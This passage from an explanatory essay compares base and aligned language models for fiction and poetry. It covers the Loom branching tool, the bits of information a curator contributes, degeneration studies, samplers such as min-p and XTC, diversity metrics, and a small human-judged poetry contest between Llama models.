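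socketteer, in *loom*, the program's public code repository, lists commands for splitting a passage in two, merging it with its parent, moving it to another parent and saving an edit as a new sibling, so that the original survives. Another command replaces a single word with one of the model's alternatives. Reynolds and McDonell also wanted writers to combine the best parts of two branches, which the model cannot do by itself in ordinary generation. Their interface lets one passage have several parents, so two separate plots can lead to the same ending, and it even allows loops for stories about time travel.

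Reynolds and McDonell distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that the branches expose. Dynamic multiplicity is uncertainty about what happens next in a given situation, such as whether the baker will obey the council. Interpretational multiplicity is uncertainty about the situation itself, because the text so far leaves something open. For example, the frame gives no reason for the council's objection to the oven, so the reason could be a fire risk in one branch and a feud with a councillor in another without contradicting the text. A writer who reads ten continuations can therefore see which facts the draft leaves open, and either settle them in the next edit or keep them open on purpose.

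Branching after every fixed number of tokens wastes effort, because at some points one token has more than a 99% chance of coming next and forcing an alternative produces nonsense. At other points, the probability is spread over many tokens, all of which could be worth following. Reynolds and McDonell's adaptive branching samples different tokens at each point until their combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a token with a 99% chance would usually be enough on its own, and the text would continue without branching. After "The baker opened the", at least four of the six words would be needed, and each would start its own branch.

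The paper's best evidence from users is a beta test with five people. They wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with GPT-3, and three of them reported a creative freedom they had not imagined before. They also found it surprisingly easy to keep a long story coherent despite GPT-3's short memory, because they could reject any branch that contradicted earlier events. The developers made these observations themselves on a small group, did not compare Loom with a plain text box, and had no outside readers judge the stories.

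The less flattering findings are more useful to tool designers. Interface flaws could easily damage users' sense that the work was theirs. When generating text was easy but editing it was awkward, people became passive and relied almost entirely on the model's output, as if they were playing a text adventure. The developers responded by making editing easier. They also added floating notes after noticing that users kept a separate file open for passages they wanted to save.

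### One fork from 2026

*First Cloth* (2026) records a very small tree in full, including the probabilities. The tree dates from 9 June 2026 and is the earliest surviving one from coloom, a new branching tool. A programmer called Clément supplied the opening, "The two of them sat at the loom, human and machine," and gpt-4-base, a base version of GPT-4, wrote two continuations. The probabilities were published as natural logarithms and are converted to percentages here.

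| Next word | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| working | −1.88 | 15.3% |
| and | −2.39 | 9.2% |
| weaving | −2.88 | 5.6% |
| the | −3.35 | 3.5% |
| their | −3.58 | 2.8% |
| as | −3.78 | 2.3% |

The first continuation began with "working" and became a romance, in which a woman called Becky feels electricity run up her arm as her fingers touch the machine's. The second, which began with "as", describes a boy and the loom working faster and faster while an old woman grows distant and the loom becomes a computer. The second continuation stops mid-sentence because it reached the token limit.

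The second story is stranger, and it came from a word outside the model's top five. A tool that offered writers only the five most likely openings would never have shown it. Lowering the temperature would have had almost the same effect. At temperature 1, "working" was 6.7 times as likely as "as", and at 0.5 it would have been 45 times as likely. This fork shows how early two continuations can separate. A single example can't establish that unlikely words lead to better stories, and most of them probably don't.

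### Who supplies the quality?

Anyone who sees a good story from Loom can object that the writer, not the model, made it good. The writer threw away everything bad and kept what was left. The amount of choice involved is easy to calculate. Suppose the writer picks one of eight continuations at each of twenty points. The number of possible paths is

$$8^{20}=2^{60}\approx 1.15\times10^{18}$$

Picking one path out of 2^60, or about a quintillion, takes 60 bits of information, three bits per choice. The writer reads only 160 continuations to do this, eight in each of twenty rounds. If each continuation is 50 tokens long, the writer reads 8,000 tokens to get a story of 1,000.

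At 2.2 bits of surprise per token, the figure from the baker example, 1,000 tokens contain 2,200 bits, so the sixty bits from the writer's choices are less than 3% of the total. The frame contributes more than the choices do. Gwern's *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* (2025) estimates at most half a bit per character for image prompts, which are unusually predictable. Even at that rate, the roughly 500 characters of the Humber Quarterly frame contain about 250 bits.

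The essay counts bits the same way for a finished illustration of a staring eye in a jar. Gwern's choices come to less than 65 bits: about 20 from the prompt, 20 from several rounds of choosing the best of four images, 13 from earlier ratings that adapted the image generator to Gwern's taste, and the rest from a style reference and some editing. A typical blog illustration, the first result from a prompt of one to three words, gets less than 10 bits. Gwern guesses that the better picture took around 100 times the effort for about six times the information. In a related example, Kreminski (2025) uses pictures generated from the phrase "cat pirate" to illustrate how much a more detailed prompt can change the informational content of the output.

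The writer may use many of the 60 bits just to reject failed continuations. If five of the eight continuations are broken, rejecting them takes log₂(8/3), or 1.4 bits, and choosing among the three good ones takes the other 1.6. Over twenty rounds, that makes 28 bits for screening and 32 for taste. A better model would produce fewer broken continuations, so more of the 60 bits would reflect the writer's taste.

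Bits measure how much someone chose, not whether the choices were good, and a single bit can decide whether the baker dies. A better test of the objection is to keep the reader the same and change the model, which Gwern did informally. With the largest version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on poetry, Gwern had to read 50 to 100 poems to find one worth showing. With GPT-3 and a good prompt, Gwern had to read about five, and sometimes three. The selection fell from roughly six bits per poem to two, while Gwern's opinion of the results went up. If the reader had supplied most of the quality, less selection should have made the poems worse. Gwern was the only judge and knew which model had written each poem, but a tenfold difference is hard to explain by enthusiasm alone.

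*Language Ex Machina*, an essay by code-davinci-002, the model behind *I Am Code*, is a stronger case for the writer. janus curated it in Loom with occasional edits. The first prompt was only the heading "Natural Language as Executable Code" and the symbol that begins a quotation. The model supplied an epigraph credited to William Gibson and went on to philosophize about language, probability and ghosts. Most of the essay's links lead nowhere. janus writes that the selection steered the essay toward a set of ideas janus already had in mind and later wrote about, and that every passage kept had to make some kind of sense.

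That direction came from a person, since a model that samples one token at a time has no access to janus's plan for the essay. janus also had a practical reason to be strict. Each chosen passage becomes part of the prompt, so its quality affects the passages that follow. Twenty good choices in a row can therefore achieve more than twenty separate ones.

The value of choosing also depends on how much the options differ, as it did for the editors of *I Am Code*. If quality again follows a bell curve, the expected score of the best of n continuations is

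$$\mu+\sigma\,m_n$$

where μ and σ are the model's average and standard deviation, as before, and m_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.42 for n = 8. With the same made-up scores, in which the base model has the lower average but twice the spread, the results are:

| Continuations to choose from | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
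| 8 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| 16 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 32 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 64 | 7.7 | 7.3 |

Choosing from eight options adds 2.8 points to the base model's passage and 1.4 to the aligned model's. The reader does the same work in both cases, so the gain depends on the model's variety as well as the reader's choice. In this example, though, the base model needs nearly thirty options to catch up. A writer who doesn't want to read that many might be better off with an aligned model, although the direction of the story and the effect of each choice on the next passage could change this, which nobody in the beta test measured.

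### Gwern's proposals for aligned models

By 2025, Gwern was trying to get good writing mostly from aligned models. *Generative AI mode collapse*, on Gwern's site, argues that preference training cripples creative writing by making the outputs all sound alike. Gwern's *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025) collects several ways around this.

A brainstorming prompt tells the model to generate many ideas, rank them and develop the best, which moves some of the choosing from the writer to the model. Gwern used versions of it for a series of poems and short fictions and concluded that models had finally reached the point where "you can curate good stuff out of them".

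In another method, Gwern asks a chatbot for edits to a piece of writing, then gives them back to the model as anti-examples, changes to avoid. The chatbot's edits tend to push the writing towards standard chatbot prose. In a test on a very short story by the novelist Robin Sloan, the model's suggestions improved when Gwern reversed them, particularly if the model first had to work out why its earlier suggestions were bad. Gwern thinks that models often treat feedback superficially because they don't apply their reasoning to it.

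The remaining proposals give the model more information about the writer. It can extract a manual of style from the writer's past work, or interview the writer with questions chosen to reveal as much as possible. Gwern suggests combining the manual, the interview answers and the anti-examples into one long, reusable prompt. Like the magazine frame, this prompt narrows down whose writing should come next, but with explicit instructions. Gwern also recommends large models over small ones, warning that small models with mode collapse are bad for searching through ideas. Ranking fifty ideas is not much use if forty of them are the same. The evidence for all of these methods is Gwern's own experience, with no blind comparison.

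### Tools and models in 2026

Loomsidian, a version of Loom for the note-taking program Obsidian, is the easiest successor to try for anyone who already keeps drafts there. According to its instructions, reproduced in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, pressing Control and Space adds several continuations at the cursor as children of the current passage. Obsidian Stats counted 5,970 downloads and 26 code changes over the year to May 2026. The latest change was then 166 days old, so somebody was still maintaining the plug-in, slowly, in late 2025. Exoloom runs in a web browser, and Tapestry Loom is a desktop program built around the same kind of tree. coloom dates only from June 2026.

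The original Loom still works as a reference for the others, although socketteer warns that it is unstable and poorly documented. Its instructions cover running a base model on the writer's own computer, using Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the example. Compressed to about 4.5 bits per parameter, that model takes up 4.5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, which did best at matching English styles in Milička and colleagues' test, would need about 228 gigabytes at the same compression, so most writers would have to rent a machine to run it.

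Published weights remain usable after a company turns to other projects, so a writer in late 2026 can still choose from several generations of open base models. Besides Meta's, these include the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. The newer ones are not always closer to raw web text. Olmo 3's base training, for example, included instructions and answers.

The best-known closed models are harder to get in base form. Anthropic offers only aligned versions of Claude. OpenAI published GPT-2 as a base model in 2019, but released only post-trained versions of its gpt-oss models in 2025. *First Cloth* shows that at least one outside user could still use gpt-4-base in June 2026, though OpenAI has never made it generally available. A writer who builds a book around such a model risks losing access to it, as the editors of *I Am Code* did when OpenAI restricted theirs.

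## Repetition, drift and incoherence in base-model text

A writer using Loom can discard a broken continuation before the model builds on it, but when a base model writes a whole story in one go, the text may fall into a loop, turn into another kind of document or contradict its own plot. These failures also complicate the claim that base models are more creative, because most automatic measures of variety will give high scores to a set of stories that each go wrong in a different way.

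### Loops and nonsense in GPT-2

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) is the standard study of the problem. The researchers used GPT-2 Large, a base model with 762 million parameters that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They prompted it with openings of up to 40 tokens from web documents outside its training data, and generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method (a rule for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities).

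Some of the methods look for the most probable text. Greedy decoding is the same as a temperature of 0. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps those with the highest total probability. It works well for translation, where the source text leaves little freedom. In one test, GPT-2 was prompted to continue a news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With 32 partial texts, beam search produced a continuation that attributed the discovery to the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, then repeated the university's name over and over. With 64 or more, it returned no continuation.

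Sampling from the full distribution produced nonsense instead. The unicorns became "Bolivian Cavalleros", and a professor explained that they say "Lunch, marge." Holtzman and colleagues blamed the long tail of unlikely tokens. If the tail holds 5% of the probability, a model generating 200 tokens will draw from it about ten times, and each bad draw becomes part of the text it continues.

Their remedy was nucleus sampling, the top-p cutoff from the baker example. An older method, top-k sampling, always keeps the same number of tokens. With k at 40, it keeps 39 poor choices after "Once upon a" and may discard hundreds of good ones after "The baker's name was". Nucleus sampling keeps a single token in the first case and hundreds in the second.

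| Decoding method | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Full distribution | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

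Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprise per token, measured in bits. That average is about 3.6 bits for human text and 0.6 for greedy text. A passage counts as a loop if it ends with a phrase repeated at least three times. HUSE combines people's ratings of how typical a text seems with the model's probabilities. A score near 1 means a classifier can hardly tell the model's texts from human ones.

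Nucleus sampling had the highest HUSE score and the perplexity closest to human text, although top-k with k at 640 was nearly as good. Both methods cut off the tail of the distribution, which gives some human words a probability of zero and would have put their HUSE scores near 0, so the researchers mixed 10% of the original distribution back in when calculating them. A more useful result for writers is that text generated at temperature 0.7 with top-k at 40, then a common combination, looped about thirty times as often as human text. The editors of *I Am Code* also used a temperature of 0.7, which may account for some of their loops.

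*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later gave a theoretical reason for excluding low-probability tokens when sampling. A language model's architecture limits which probability distributions it can represent, so it can give small probabilities to tokens that could never occur in a given position. The paper proves that a suitable threshold guarantees that every remaining token has some chance of occurring in real text, though the threshold may also exclude some good tokens.

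Holtzman and colleagues also suggested that the most probable text is so bad because people avoid stating the obvious, so human writing keeps moving into less predictable words. They thought larger models trained the same way were unlikely to solve the problem.

### What has changed since GPT-2

Loops start less often than that prediction implied. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that looping became less severe as models grew and instruction-tuning data improved. It then returned in reasoning models, whose training examples include a lot of backtracking and rechecking. Base models get only part of that earlier improvement because they are not instruction-tuned.

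*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found loops or other degenerate text in 6.8% of generations. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek's models and 10.3% for Alibaba's Qwen models, and the repeated phrases averaged 186 characters. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tested two aligned models with prose prompts and found loops in 7% of generations from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and none from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. These studies define loops differently from the GPT-2 study, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

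Large base models can also stay coherent for longer. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model came first in Milička and colleagues' English test, which would be unlikely if its continuations regularly lost coherence. Smaller base models still need help, such as the human-written openings that Peeperkorn and colleagues gave to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Researchers still disagree about what causes loops. One explanation is that repetitive training text teaches a model to repeat. Another is that the trained network contains copying mechanisms. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) mentions two candidates: induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next, and specialized "repetition neurons".

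*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) compared pretrained models trained on the same text. Each model started from two random tokens and repeatedly added its most likely next token, with only the last two tokens visible. A small Pythia model ended up repeating one token forever in 43% of runs, compared with 5% for GPT-Neo, a model of similar size. The training text therefore can't fully explain this behaviour. But the effect disappeared in four of six models when they could see 16 tokens, so it may have little to do with loops in a story.

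### Loops that reinforce themselves

Each repetition of a phrase makes another more likely. Holtzman and colleagues found this for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports an experiment on pruned models, which have had some of their parameters removed. When the prompt repeated the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place" several times, the probability of each word in the sentence quickly rose to nearly 1.

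Chen and Wang worked out when a model can still escape. If a sentence has L tokens and the model gives the next repeated token a probability of q at every step, the chance of m more full repetitions is

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ more repetitions}) = q^{Lm}$$

In practice q differs from token to token, and the formula becomes a product of all those probabilities. For a ten-token sentence:

| Probability of each repeated token | One more repetition | Ten more | Ten more with top-p 0.9 |
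|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 100% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 100% |

The last column shows a side effect of nucleus sampling, which cuts off unlikely tokens to prevent nonsense. Once the repeated token has a probability of at least p, it is the only token in the nucleus, and the program discards every alternative. If that happens at every position in the repeated sentence, the loop can't end.

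Chen and Wang repeated sentences and other short pieces of text up to 200 times in the prompts of eleven aligned models. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the pieces were inescapable over the last ten repetitions, meaning the model could only continue the repetition. No pieces were inescapable when Chen and Wang sampled from the full distribution. Lowering the temperature makes it easier for a model to get stuck repeating. If the program applies a temperature of 0.7 before a top-p of 0.9, a repeated token becomes the only possible choice once the model gives it a probability of about 0.82.

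Penalties on repetition can break a loop, but a fixed penalty may be too weak when the model gives the repeated token a probability near 1. DRY, a sampler popular with people who run models locally, applies a penalty that grows exponentially with the length of the passage the model is copying. By default, it restarts its count of that length at every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, to protect formatting. Chen and Wang found that this lets some loops continue. All 199 loops that DRY failed to stop in their free-generation tests never went more than seven tokens without one of these characters.

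Fiction is prone to this problem because dialogue is full of quotation marks and line breaks. If a model keeps writing "No," he said on a new line, DRY imposes little or no penalty. Chen and Wang's solution counts how many times the same continuation has occurred, whatever the punctuation. Adding it to DRY cut the loops in 1,800 pieces of structured text from 167 to 34. They didn't test it on stories, where it might also penalize a refrain. Gwern left repetition penalties off for that reason.

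### Drift into another document

A base model learns from whole documents, and a story on a web page usually has other text around it, such as comments, adverts, a note about the author and a link to the next story. These documents normally move from the story to other material, so some drift is accurate prediction.

GPT-2 drifted off topic within a paragraph. Holtzman and colleagues prompted it with a sentence about young whales stranded on the coast of Western Australia. With top-k sampling, it immediately wrote about a damaged pumping station, then gave a link to a web page about killer whale catastrophes. With nucleus sampling, it inserted a photographer's copyright notice, then began to write about petrels as if they were the whales.

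Even a small risk of drift matters over the length of a story. Suppose each token has a 0.2% chance of taking the text out of the story for good, and the risk never changes. The share of 1,000-token stories that stay intact is

$$(1-0.002)^{1000}\approx 0.135$$

or about 13.5%. Half of the stories would have gone wrong by token 347. The risk has to be very low before long stories become safe:

| Chance of leaving per token | 500 tokens intact | 1,000 tokens intact | 5,000 tokens intact |
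|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 37% | 13.5% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.05% | 78% | 61% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 90% | 61% |

This calculation is idealized, because the real risk is probably much higher at a paragraph break or the end of a scene than in the middle of a sentence. If all the risk fell on paragraph breaks, one every 100 tokens, an 18% risk at each of ten breaks would also produce about 13.5%. The difference affects the remedy, since top-p at 0.95 would usually remove a 0.2% option in mid-sentence but could easily keep an 18% option at a break.

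The same figures help explain why Loom suits base models. At a drift rate of 0.2% per token, about 90% of 50-token continuations stay in the story, so a writer who generates eight can normally choose from seven. Drift after a proper ending hardly matters, since the writer can delete the comments and keep the story.

### Lost plot facts

A story can also stop making sense without repeating itself or leaving its genre. For example, the baker's brother might die in the second scene and make a phone call in the fourth, or the council might remove the baker's oven and the baker still be using it a page later.

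Sampling causes some of these errors. Suppose the brother is called Alan, and the model gives that name a probability of 0.97 each of the twenty times the story needs it. Sampling from the full distribution would get the name right every time in only 54% of stories. Top-p at 0.95, though it can trap a model in a loop, would prevent all of these mistakes because the nucleus would contain only "Alan".

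A cutoff can't help if the model's probabilities no longer reflect what the story has established. If the model gives a 60% probability to the oven still being there and 40% to its being gone, both options pass the cutoff. The one the program draws becomes part of the prompt, and the model has to continue a text that may already contradict itself. In very long stories, the early scenes may also no longer fit in the prompt.

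The standard measures are poor at detecting contradictions in a plot. N-gram counts and embedding distances hardly change if a character dies and later makes a phone call. The 200-token passages in the GPT-2 study were also too short to contain much of a plot.

### Min-p and XTC

Min-p and XTC are newer samplers that aim to keep surprising words without letting in nonsense. Min-p sets its cutoff relative to the most likely token. It keeps token i if

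$$p_i \geq \beta \max_j p_j$$

where β is a setting, often between 0.05 and 0.2. If the top token has a probability of 0.97 and β is 0.05, the cutoff is 0.0485 and nothing else survives. If the top token has only 0.05, the cutoff falls to 0.0025 and many words remain. Top-p can go wrong at that second kind of step. Suppose reasonable words hold 80% of the probability and thousands of bad ones share the rest. With p at 0.95, top-p has to accept bad words until it has another 15%, whereas min-p can reject them all.

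XTC, short for "exclude top choices", removes tokens from the top of the list. It finds every token with a probability above a threshold, such as 0.1. If there are at least two, it removes all but the least likely of them, either every time or in a set fraction of cases. If only one token passes the threshold, as "time" might after "Once upon a", XTC does nothing.

For "The baker opened the", the samplers give these probabilities at temperature 1:

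| Next word | No cutoff | Top-p 0.95 | Min-p 0.2 | XTC, threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oven | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0 |
| door | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0 |
| shop | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0 |
| letter | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| window | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.30 |
| grave | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

With β at 0.05, min-p would keep all six words. XTC makes "grave" five times as likely, but it would do the same for every bad word in the tail of a real vocabulary, so it makes sense to cut the tail first, for example with min-p.

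*Turning Up the Heat* (2024), by Minh Nguyen and colleagues, introduced min-p and claimed that it improves both quality and diversity. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), by Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, disputes that claim after re-examining the data. Participants had rated short paragraphs from three samplers, but the original paper left out the scores for plain temperature sampling, a third of the total. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with each of the other two samplers on quality and diversity at three temperatures, for a total of twelve tests. Min-p was significantly better in five of them, but after a correction for multiple tests, only the advantage in one test of quality at a temperature of 3 remained significant.

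Nguyen and colleagues restored the missing scores and ran a new study in which people read a complete story. Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p was ahead only at settings where every sampler scored worse than it did at other settings. A novelist who wants the best story could use a lower temperature instead. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested base and aligned models on school mathematics problems and found little difference between samplers given the same amount of tuning. This is one of the few comparisons to include base models, but it is weak evidence about fiction. The human ratings are more relevant, and they suggest that min-p may limit the damage at very high temperatures without producing better writing overall.

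In *XTC*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) report stronger results for their method, which they tested on four aligned models with 12 to 70 billion parameters. The share of distinct two-word sequences within a text rose by 11% to 15%, and repeated three-word sequences fell by 27% to 47%. In a blind test with 150 paid raters and 100 pairs of texts from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, XTC won on creativity in 62.3% of comparisons and lost in 21.0%, and it won or tied on quality in 84.4%.

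XTC seems to vary the wording more than the stories. On the same Gemma model, the average embedding distance between stories was 0.291 without XTC and 0.293 with a medium setting. A stronger setting raised it to 0.352, about the same as a temperature of 1.3 without XTC. Combining the stronger setting with that temperature gave 0.448. XTC also hurt performance on tasks that need exact answers, and code began to fail much more often at fairly low settings.

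The inventor of XTC worked on the study, and two of its authors had worked on min-p, so an independent test would be valuable. None of the four models tested was a base model. XTC addresses a tendency to choose the safest of several good words, which people complain about mainly in aligned models. A base model already spreads its probability over more words, and moving it further from the most likely ones could increase drift.

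### How much of the variety is error?

Given these failures, some of base models' extra variety may consist of mistakes, which is a serious objection to praising them for it. Self-BLEU measures how much each text in a set overlaps with the others, so a lower score means more diversity. In Holtzman and colleagues' study, human texts scored 0.31 and GPT-2's samples from the full distribution scored 0.28. GPT-2 therefore counted as more diverse than people, even though its samples included incoherent text such as the passage about Bolivian Cavalleros.

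Drift can also inflate embedding distance. Suppose a model writes fifty stories about a baker, with an average distance of 0.3 between them. If ten of them turn into adverts, recipes and comment threads, each 0.8 away from everything else, the average for the whole set rises to 0.48, although the other forty stories are no more varied than before.

Peeperkorn and colleagues' results suggest that error isn't the whole explanation. In their experiment, more of the aligned models' stories fell within the range of human ones (higher precision), which fits the objection. But the base models' stories covered more of the human ones (higher recall), which pure nonsense shouldn't do. The recall evidence isn't decisive, because the method draws a circle around each generated text that reaches its third-nearest neighbour. An isolated, odd text gets a large circle, and some human stories may fall inside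 it by accident.

### Counting only the good outputs

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measured variety among outputs of acceptable quality, which they call effective semantic diversity, to try to avoid counting errors as diversity. They tested base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, in small and 70-billion-parameter sizes, and versions of each after SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning.

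Most of the work used computer programs, because a computer can check them without a human or AI judge. The researchers wrote 108 open-ended tasks that specified a program's input but not what the program should do with it. For example, one task supplied lists of four numbers and asked for any function that processed them. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program passed if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test, and two programs counted as the same if they always returned the same results.

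Shypula and colleagues found that base models scored as the most diverse on an ordinary embedding measure. When quality was also counted, the preference-tuned models (those trained with DPO or reinforcement learning) scored well above the base models because they produced many more working programs. Among programs that passed, however, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the SFT models did.

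An example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model writes 32 stories, four of them good and all four different. An aligned model writes 30 good ones, but they contain only ten different ideas. The aligned model has produced ten good ideas to the base model's four, even though any two of its good stories are much more likely to share an idea.

For fiction, the researchers used 100 prompts from the same Reddit collection as Peeperkorn and colleagues. Stories have no equivalent of a program that runs, so GPT-4.1 mini, a small aligned model from OpenAI, rated the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for two stories was

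$$d = V_1 \times V_2 \times (1-S)$$

where V₁ and V₂ are their quality ratings and S is their similarity. The results below are effect sizes, which express the gap between two kinds of model in standard deviations. A positive number means that the second kind scored higher, and anything beyond 0.8 in either direction counts as large.

| Comparison on story prompts | Quality | Diversity, ignoring quality | Diversity, weighted by quality |
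|---|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT | +2.19 | −2.61 | +1.66 |
| Base to DPO | +1.51 | −4.27 | +0.89 |
| Base to reinforcement learning | +4.88 | −5.68 | +3.91 |
| SFT to all preference-tuned models | +2.36 | −2.39 | +1.54 |

Post-training made the stories much more alike, but the judge also rated them higher in quality, and that gain outweighed the loss of diversity. This is good evidence that raw diversity scores overstate the practical advantage of base models. An aligned model is probably the better choice for anyone who needs a hundred usable stories and doesn't plan to read thousands.

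The result is less secure for fiction than for programs because the stories had no pass-or-fail test. The formula multiplies the two stories' quality ratings, so the ranking depends heavily on the judge's scale. Suppose two base-model stories are each rated 0.4 for quality and have a similarity of 0.3, for a score of 0.11. Two aligned stories rated 0.8 with a similarity of 0.7 score 0.19. If the judge had rated the base stories 0.55 instead, they would score 0.21, higher than the aligned pair. A judge model that favours the polished style of aligned stories could therefore determine the ranking.

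Shypula and colleagues also didn't repeat the passing-only comparison for stories, so their data cannot show whether a base model's good stories are more varied than an aligned model's. For a writer who selects as heavily as the editors of *I Am Code* did, this is the most important comparison, because a high failure rate adds reading time but does not lower the quality of the book.

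## A poetry contest between base and aligned Llama models

West and Potts had people judge poems by a base model and two aligned versions of it. Failed attempts were thrown out first and the best poem won, so the contest is closer to how an editor chooses than most diversity measures are. The results support the *I Am Code* editors' view of base models, but they rest on a few very short poems.

### The setup

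The base model was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Llama-Instruct is Meta's aligned version, trained with SFT, DPO and rejection sampling (generating several answers and training on the best ones). Tulu-Full is the Allen Institute's aligned version, trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. All three share the same pretraining, so comparing them isolates the effect of alignment much better than comparing code-davinci-002 with ChatGPT.

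Each model got a simple request for a four-line poem on an everyday topic. The aligned models received it inside their chat templates, while the base model received it as plain text, sometimes worded to give more context. Some of the difference between the poems may therefore come from the templates. West and Potts kept generating until they had 20 poems of the right length, so if the base model answered with a list of exercises, they sampled again.

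The contest covered coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, with five randomly chosen poems per model on each topic. Paid raters on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific compared two poems at a time. They judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate tasks, so that one question wouldn't influence the answer to another. The four topics and three questions made twelve contests, each with 15 poems and 60 comparisons, for 720 comparisons in total.

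### From votes to a ranking

Fifteen poems form 105 possible pairs, so 60 votes can't cover them all. West and Potts turned the votes into a ranking with a variant of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every poem i a strength γᵢ. The chance that poem i beats poem j is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j}$$

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses the standard version to compare story-writing models. It describes how a program finds the strengths by searching for the values that make the recorded votes most likely. Suppose poem A beats poem B in three votes out of four, B beats C in three out of four, and nobody compares A with C. Strengths of 9, 3 and 1 fit these votes exactly, since 9/(9+3) and 3/(3+1) are both 0.75. The model then predicts that A would beat C nine times in ten. The poem with the highest strength wins the contest.

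Each poem appeared in only eight comparisons on average. If all fifteen poems were equally good and the votes were random, the luckiest one would still probably win six or seven of its eight, so the contest would have a winner even without a real difference in quality.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* avoids some of this noise by pooling all 280 votes between two models instead of ranking individual stories. The same approach would suit the poems. If the pairs were chosen randomly, about 114 of the 240 votes on originality would have compared a base poem with an aligned one. The base model's share of those votes would be more stable than the four winners, but West and Potts don't report it.

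### Original, pleasant and preferred

| Contests won, out of 4 | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu-Full | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model won every contest for originality and none for pleasantness. Its poems also had the lowest median preference rank of the three models, 10.5 out of 15, although one poem came first on its topic.

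West and Potts also measured how closely the rankings agreed, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Preference had an average correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. If the rankings were unrelated, an average over four contests of 15 poems would typically fall within about 0.13 of zero, so the link with pleasantness is probably real, but the one with originality could easily be zero. Raters ignored originality more than they disliked it when they chose a favourite, which matters because preference training relies on choices like these.

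The coffee poems show the difference in style. The base model's poem, which won on originality, opens with "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine" and ends with a command for the brain to wake up. The winner on pleasantness begins "Rich aroma fills the air" and calls coffee "a soothing friend". A figure credits the second poem to Tulu-Full, but the appendix lists it under Llama-Instruct. The appendix is almost certainly right, because all five of its Llama-Instruct coffee poems contain the words "lifting fog". All five of Llama-Instruct's sleep poems begin with "Softly".

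The base model's poems are more mixed. One coffee poem tempts the drinker to add "a drop of poison", while another reads like advertising copy ("Aromatic and smooth, a cup to cherish"). The winning poems also have weaknesses. The prize-winning poem muddles its chemistry, since caffeine keeps people awake by blocking adenosine. The sleep poem that raters found most original uses "thy" to address sleep and could pass for a minor Romantic sonnet. It stands out among ten rhyming aligned poems about dreams, but a poetry editor might well call it derivative.

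### How much four wins can prove

If each model had the same chance of winning, the base model would take all four originality contests with a probability of

$$\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^4=\frac{1}{81}\approx 1.2\%$$

That is unlikely enough to take seriously, especially since the editors of *I Am Code* had already predicted which model would win. The results in the other two columns of the table are much closer to chance. A model with a one-in-three chance in each contest wins none of four about 20% of the time, and one or none about 59% of the time. The base model's low median rank is therefore better evidence that people disliked its poems than the fact that it won only once on preference.

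Four wins are also weak evidence about the size of the advantage. A model that wins only 47% of such contests would win four in a row about one time in twenty.

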